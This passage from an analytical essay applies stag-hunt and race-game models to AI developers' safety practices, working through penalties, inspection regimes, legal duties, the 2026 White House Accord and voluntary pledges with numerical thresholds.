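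The loss from being careful alone may be smaller than the race game implies. In the short race, a developer that is careful alone gets nothing, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause. If investors or customers rewarded a developer for being careful alone, then at a setback risk of 0.70 safety would become risk-dominant once the reward exceeded 35 per cent of what each of two careful developers earns, and racing would stop being an equilibrium at 45 per cent. One jump in the share price does not establish a lasting reward of that size, and investors may have been responding to something else.

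In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive describes a similar reward in the job market (Amodei, 2026). He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If he is right, a visible precaution attracts staff whether or not rivals adopt it, which raises the payoff from being careful alone. The evidence is his own recollection, though, and the effect can only work for practices that job candidates can see.

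How other developers respond to these pauses could indicate how dangerous they think the race is. Suppose two of a developer's five rivals are pausing at the same time. The developer's payoff from pausing too would be 0.40, whether the setback risk is 0.85 or 0.70. Its payoff from racing would be 0.32 at the higher risk and 0.63 at the lower. The comparison is rough, since a delay of a few weeks is much less than full caution, and the pauses may not have overlapped. Constantin notes that the day before Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited AI self-improvement for its model's latest advance.

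### Attempts to move together

In June 2026 Anthropic set out what a joint pause would require. Several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026), and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic argued that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. This is the reasoning of a player in a stag hunt who needs every other player to cooperate but cannot observe most of them.

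In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic's warning was a genuine call to slow down. OpenAI, by contrast, said in the same week that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Developers came closest to a joint move on 29 September 2026, when executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on each model during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. The companies also agreed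 to meet regularly to set standards.

The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms similarly. In the theory's terms, its weakness is that the auditors report to each company's own board. A developer that wants to be careful only while its rivals are careful needs to know what the rivals' auditors found. The signatories are all American, although Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed a few days earlier to share information about AI dangers, according to Condon.

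Two further proposals appeared on the same day as Anthropic's delay. Amodei asked for a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators based inside companies, a limit on how fast AI may improve AI, and control over the pace of the frontier. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want the laboratories to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, thought that limits that keep evolving amount to no limits.

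In June both companies said what others would have to do, and in November they said what they would accept themselves. But the proposals are so far only talk, and talk helps most where mutual safety is already an equilibrium.

### Norms that have become law

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. Williams and Freund point out that New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act also build on the companies' frameworks. Developers can show that they comply with the European act by signing a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign.

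How much a legal duty changes developers' payoffs depends on the penalty. At a setback risk of 0.70, a fine for racing would make safety risk-dominant if it exceeded about 17.5 per cent of the expected payoff to each of two careful developers. If that payoff were 10 billion dollars, the fine would have to exceed 1.75 billion. California's maximum fine is one million dollars per violation. The European act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, which for the largest firms comes much closer to the threshold.

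The laws also do more to secure publication, which was already the most robust practice, than to secure the expensive safeguards that developers have made conditional on one another's conduct. Under SB 53 a developer sets most of the content of its own framework, so it can comply by writing an undemanding one and following it. Because it must follow what it writes, it has a reason to commit to less. Anthropic meets its legal obligations in a separate document, which leaves it free to revise its voluntary policy.

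Legal requirements can also disappear. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, and Congress has debated whether a federal law should override state laws. Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. If it set a maximum instead, developers in California could suddenly lose a legal duty, and they would then keep the practice only if it had already become a convention.

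### What so short a record can show

These events cannot show which convention the industry would follow in the long run. Most of the evidence consists of documents and announcements, which may differ from what happens inside a company, and the least visible lapses don't appear in them. The leading developers also respond to the same incidents, the same investors and the same president, so when six companies change course in one autumn, a single event may have caused all six changes.

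There is too little data to estimate even how often developers' safety norms lapse. If a company reconsiders its written safety policy about once a year, six companies have made about 19 such decisions since September 2023. With a lapse rate of 1 per cent per decision, the chance of seeing no lapse in 19 decisions is 83 per cent. With a rate of 5 per cent, it is 38 per cent. Counting lapses does not help much, because people disagree about what qualifies. Some observers consider Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy a broken promise, while others consider it an honest correction.

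The record is also short compared with the waits that the theory predicts, covering only about 28 six-week periods. If six developers began by racing and each tried caution by mistake in 10 per cent of periods, there would be a 64 per cent chance that they raced the whole time at a setback risk of 0.85, where safety is the long-run convention. At 0.70, where racing is the long-run convention, the chance would be almost 100 per cent. Three years of uninterrupted racing would therefore raise the odds that the risk is 0.70 rather than 0.85 by a factor of only about 1.6. At a mistake rate of 1 per cent, the odds would hardly change.

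## What would make a safety convention last

When the setback risk is 0.70, developers can sustain mutual safety, but lapses by one or two of ten developers can end it. If mutual safety is worth 1 to each developer, a racer earns 0.9 against a careful rival and 0.45 against another racer, while a careful developer earns nothing against a racer. Governments or the developers themselves could change these payoffs, forbid some developers to race, inspect all developers, or rely on pledges backed by sanctions.

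### Penalties and rewards

Suppose a racing developer faces a penalty *F*, whatever its rival does. Safety becomes risk-dominant when 1 + 0 exceeds (0.9 − *F*) + (0.45 − *F*), that is, when *F* > 0.175. Racing stops being an equilibrium when *F* > 0.45, because 0.45 − *F* is then negative. Between these two thresholds, the long run favours safety, but an industry that already races keeps racing until enough developers choose safety by mistake.

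A reward of the same size for every careful developer has the same two thresholds, because only the difference between the payoffs matters. But it costs far more, because a reward that works is paid to every developer in every period, while an effective penalty is rarely collected.

Small groups that imitate need a larger penalty. Safety becomes the long-run convention at about 0.26 with ten developers and 0.32 with six. These are the figures for ten:

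| Penalty | Mistakes that end racing | Lapses that end safety | Average life of safety at 1% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 periods |
| 0.10 | 8 | 3 | 8,800 |
| 0.175 | 7 | 4 | 500,000 |
| 0.26 | 5 | 6 | 4.9 billion |

A penalty of 0.10 leaves racing as the long-run convention, but it extends the expected life of mutual safety from ten periods to 8,800, or about a thousand years at six weeks per period. If developers are already careful and the race will last only a few years, a penalty below both thresholds may be enough to preserve safety until the race ends. This holds only if lapses are rare, because at a lapse rate of 10 per cent the same penalty preserves safety for about 14 periods.

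*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposal that developers share extraordinary AI profits broadly. In the short race, giving a fixed fraction of the prize to the public doesn't change what a developer prefers to do, because it lowers every payoff in the same proportion. Giving part of a racer's winnings to the careful rival it has beaten does change the developer's incentives. Safety becomes risk-dominant when the transfer exceeds 19 per cent of the winnings, and racing stops being an equilibrium at 50 per cent.

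These calculations use the expected penalty, so if a racer has a one in five chance of being caught, the fine has to be five times as large, 0.875 instead of 0.175. A fine imposed only after a disaster has no effect in this model, because the developer has already lost everything in the setback.

The thresholds also assume that developers race in pairs. Han and colleagues find that when several teams compete in one race, the zone in which developers choose safety by themselves disappears, since a larger group is more likely to contain a racer who takes the whole prize. If ten developers are all careful, each can expect a tenth of the prize. At a setback risk of 0.70, a developer that raced while the other nine stayed careful would earn 4.5 times as much as by being careful, so the penalty would have to exceed 3.5 for mutual safety even to be an equilibrium.

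A safety standard can also backfire if it applies to the wrong firm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general system and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. Suppose each pays the square of the safety it adds, and they split equally a revenue of 2 per unit of final safety. Each then adds 0.5, for a total of 1.0. If a law requires only the second company to ensure that final safety is at least 0.9, the first adds nothing, because the second must make up the difference anyway, and total safety falls to 0.9. The paper finds that sufficiently strong standards on both companies can raise safety and leave both better off.

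### Starting a convention and keeping it

In other coordination problems, too, a convention that can exist is not always the one selected in the long run. Dong and Wu (2026), in *Building a Sovereign Benchmark*, study financial institutions that decide whether to maintain the systems needed to use a government's bonds as common collateral. Each user's benefit is the bond's quality, *b*, times the share of institutions that use it, while the running cost differs between institutions. If nobody uses the bond, nobody wants to start.

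Dong and Wu prove that a network of users can sustain itself only if *b* reaches a threshold, *b_f*. When institutions revise by logit choice, the network is selected in the long run only if *b* exceeds a second threshold, *b_p*, which always lies between *b_f* and 2*b_f*. At *b_f*, the network's last member gains just enough to stay, but the last member of a smaller network would not, so the pull towards abandoning the bond is still stronger overall.

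If costs follow a gamma distribution with shape 2, which fits their assumptions, *b_f* is 3.35 and *b_p* is 3.59. At a quality of 3.45, between the two, a network of 68 per cent of institutions sustains itself. It collapses if membership falls below 39 per cent, and in the long run the group has almost no users nearly all the time. Mutual safety is in the same position at a setback risk of 0.70, since it can sustain itself above 0.67 but becomes risk-dominant only above 0.78.

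They find that temporary support can be enough to start a network. In the example, if only a tenth of institutions use the bond, a subsidy worth 54 per cent of each user's network benefit is just enough to make membership grow. Once membership passes 39 per cent of institutions, the government can stop paying and membership will still rise to 68 per cent.

The race works similarly. If everyone is racing, a penalty above 0.45 makes every developer careful. A lower penalty is enough if some developers are already careful. If 30 per cent of a large group are, it only has to exceed 0.285. Mutual safety remains an equilibrium after the government removes the penalty.

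Dong and Wu's proof that support can be withdrawn assumes, however, that nobody makes mistakes. With ten developers and lapses in 1 per cent of periods, mutual safety without the penalty would last about ten periods if the developers imitated each other and 234 if they chose best replies. A better design would be a high penalty, which could be brief, to get developers out of racing, followed by a penalty of about 0.10, which would have to last as long as the race.

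Temporary support cannot create a lasting safety convention if mutual safety cannot sustain itself. At a setback risk of 0.60, for example, safety lasts only while the penalty stays above 0.2. Even where safety is an equilibrium, people may not trust it, as van Huyck and colleagues' experiment suggests.

Dong and Wu also consider a permanent subsidy equal to the benefit that each user brings to the others. Long-run selection then favours whatever is best for the group. The equivalent for developers is a charge on racing equal to the harm it does to the rival, which is 1 if the rival is careful and 0.45 if the rival also races. After the charge, a racer's payoff would be −0.1 against a careful rival and 0 against another racer. With charges calculated this way, the long run favours safety at any setback risk above 0.33, which is the whole range in which mutual safety is better for developers.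 But whoever sets the charge would have to know the payoffs well enough to calculate it.

### Developers that cannot relax their precautions

A law, a charter or a controlling shareholder might forbid a developer to relax its precautions whatever its rivals do. With ten developers at a setback risk of 0.70, and the others choosing best replies, these are the mistakes that can end each convention:

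| Developers that are always careful | No penalty: end racing / end safety | Penalty of 0.10: end racing / end safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 / 2 | 6 / 4 |
| 1 | 7 / 2 | 5 / 4 |
| 2 | 6 / 2 | 4 / 4 |
| 3 | 5 / 2 | 3 / 4 |

Each fixed developer reduces by one the number of careful moves needed to end racing. It does not raise the number of lapses needed to end safety, because two lapses still make the remaining free developers race. But safety lasts longer because fewer developers can lapse. At a 1 per cent lapse rate, it lasts about 370 periods with two fixed developers, compared with 234 with none.

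One or two fixed developers are therefore far too few to change the long-run convention by themselves. Three are enough when combined with a penalty of 0.10, which is also not enough by itself. Mohammadi and colleagues derive the general condition for a large group in which a planner makes some players more willing to take the better but riskier action. In the extreme case, where those players take it unconditionally, their share of the group must exceed twice the critical share, minus one. This threshold is 64 per cent at a setback risk of 0.70, and 27 per cent with the penalty.

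It also matters whether a planner converts existing players or adds new ones. In Mohammadi and colleagues' stag hunt, the planner has to convert 34 players in a hundred, or add 51 if it leaves the existing players alone. At a setback risk of 0.70, it would have to convert about 64 developers in a hundred or add about 175 careful ones. Founding new safety-minded laboratories is therefore a weak substitute for binding the ones that already exist.

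Developers that never take precautions do much more damage. If two of the ten are like this, each of the others has at most seven careful rivals, and at a setback risk of 0.70 it needs eight to keep taking precautions itself. Mutual safety then collapses even if no one makes a mistake. With only one such developer, mutual safety lasts until one of the others lapses.

Binding too few developers can also help the racers. When two developers are always careful and the other eight race, the careful two earn 0.11 each and the racers earn 0.55 each, more than the 0.45 they would earn if everyone raced. A developer that can never relax its precautions also cannot respond in kind to a rival's small shortcuts. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude from their experiment that governance may have to make careful development viable under competitive pressure, but a rule that binds only the careful developers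 does not do that.

### Inspection

If inspectors catch and reverse 60 per cent of lapses before rivals respond, a lapse rate of 1 per cent becomes 0.4 per cent. Among ten developers that choose best replies, two lapses must coincide to end mutual safety, so the lower rate extends it from 234 periods to about 1,400. Among ten that imitate, a single lapse is enough to end it, and the lower rate extends it only from 10 periods to 25. Inspection is therefore most valuable where the convention can already survive one lapse.

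It can also change payoffs, depending on what follows discovery. In the original race game, a discovered racer loses only that round's sales. In the short race at a setback risk of 0.70, always discovering the racer therefore closes only about a fifth of the gap that keeps safety from being risk-dominant. Han and colleagues find that the outcome of the short race is the same even if a discovered racer also loses its sales in every later round.

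*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) instead models inspectors who slow down the racers they catch. In its main example, a caught racer drops to half the careful speed and still has a one in three chance of beating a careful rival. At a detection rate of 60 per cent and a setback risk of 0.70, a racer earns 0.76 against a careful rival, and the careful rival earns 0.80 instead of nothing. Being careful is then the better choice whatever the other developer does. Safety already becomes risk-dominant once inspectors catch 21 per cent of racers, and racing stops being an equilibrium at 31 per cent.

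Bova and colleagues model a system in which governments license private regulators, which can invest in good detection tools or save the money. If governments pay a bounty only for catching unsafe developers, safety doesn't last. Developers behave when they face a good regulator, the regulator then has nobody to catch and stops investing, and the developers go back to racing. Simulations with 50 regulators and 50 developers at a setback risk of 0.60 ended with low-quality regulators and unsafe developers nearly all the time.

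The remedy is to pay every regulator and take the money back from any that misses unsafe conduct it should have caught. In the same simulations, this kept many regulators investing and made unsafe conduct much rarer. The scheme requires a government that can independently find out what the regulators missed. A public agency could have the same problem if its budget depended on the number of violations it found.

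Inspection can also spread a lapse if the inspector publishes it but cannot reverse it, because other developers may then have the evidence they need to invoke their written exceptions that apply when a rival is careless.

### Sanctions, rewards and pledges between developers

Developers could also enforce a convention among themselves. In their work on incentives, Han and colleagues let a careful developer slow down a rival that plays an unsafe round, at some loss of its own speed, for instance by reporting the rival to the authorities or refusing to work with it. The developer can instead reward a careful rival by speeding it up, for instance by sharing staff or knowledge. Their simulations again use 100 developers in the short race, with a speed advantage of 1.5.

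Sanctions work even when they slow both sides equally. At a setback risk of 0.70, the sanctioning strategy becomes risk-dominant over racing once each side's speed drops by about 0.59 times the normal careful speed. In the same units, the racer then moves at 0.91 and the careful developer at 0.41, so the racer still wins. Its payoff falls only because the race now takes 109 rounds instead of 67 and the model measures payoffs per round. A racer that cared only about winning would hardly be deterred, so the result depends heavily on impatience.

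A sanction is more convincing when it does less to slow the developer that imposes it. If the careful developer gives up 0.3 of its speed to slow the racer by 1, it moves at 0.7 against the racer's 0.5 and wins.

At a setback risk of 0.20, developers are better off if all of them race. Such sanctions can still push them into mutual safety, because a racer that meets an effective sanctioner earns almost nothing. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

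Rewards avoid that problem in the simulations but are harder to sustain. At 0.70, two developers that reward each other must each gain a net 0.35 in speed before rewarding becomes risk-dominant over racing. A careful developer that accepts rewards and gives none always does better than one that gives them, so rewarders never become common. They still help indirectly, because they can displace racers before other careful developers replace the rewarders. In the dilemma zone, sanctions reduced unsafe play at least as much as rewards did, except when rewards were expensive and very effective. The model also leaves out a way rewards could backfire: if safety research advances at its own pace, speeding up careful developers gives it less time to catch up.

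Han and colleagues' later paper on voluntary commitments proposes pledges as a way to avoid over-regulation. Before each race, two developers may agree to be careful. If both agree, either can be sanctioned for breaking the pledge. If one refuses, the willing developer races too, and the refusal carries no sanction.

The last two rules remove most of the risk from the stag hunt. At a setback risk of 0.70, a developer that pledges and keeps its word earns 1 with another such developer and 0.45 with one that refuses. A developer that refuses always earns 0.45. Pledging therefore loses only the effort of making the agreement, and it is worthwhile whenever mutual safety is better than mutual racing. At a setback risk of 0.20, mutual safety isn't better, so developers refuse and race. In the simulations of Han and colleagues, racers that refused to pledge prevailed at low risk, developers that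 pledged and punished cheats at intermediate risk, and careful developers that made no pledge at high risk.

A safety convention is most vulnerable to cheats, which are developers that pledge and then race. A cheat earns 0.9 against an honest signatory if nobody sanctions it, and Han and colleagues find that some cheats persist when sanctions are inefficient. If an outside institution does the sanctioning and the setback risk is 0.70, it must slow a cheat by at least 0.39 of the careful speed for honest pledging to become risk-dominant over cheating, and by slightly more than 0.5 for the honest developer to win.

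Both the worry about over-regulation, which pledges are meant to solve, and the advice to encourage risk-taking in the long race depend on counting only the developers' payoffs. At a setback risk of 0.20, mutual racing is worse overall than mutual safety if each racer's setback does outsiders harm worth more than a third of the prize. Bova and colleagues add such harm to their own model and find that over-regulation stops being an important concern once the harm is large enough. They also warn that voluntary agreements ignore this harm and so cannot replace government rules. Once this harm is counted, the freedom to refuse a pledge is a flaw at low risk, because developers would refuse exactly where racing benefits them and endangers others.

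Pledges also work less well when developers cannot treat each rival separately. In the model, a developer can be careful against one rival and reckless against another, but a real developer usually trains one main model at a time and can't test it thoroughly for some competitors and not for others. With ten developers at a setback risk of 0.70, a pledge that takes effect only if everyone signs lets one holdout return the whole industry to racing. If the pledge binds its signatories regardless, the other nine still do better by staying careful when there is one holdout, since each earns 0.89 that way and would earn 0.85 by racing. With two holdouts, a signatory would do better by racing, earning 0.80 instead of 0.78.
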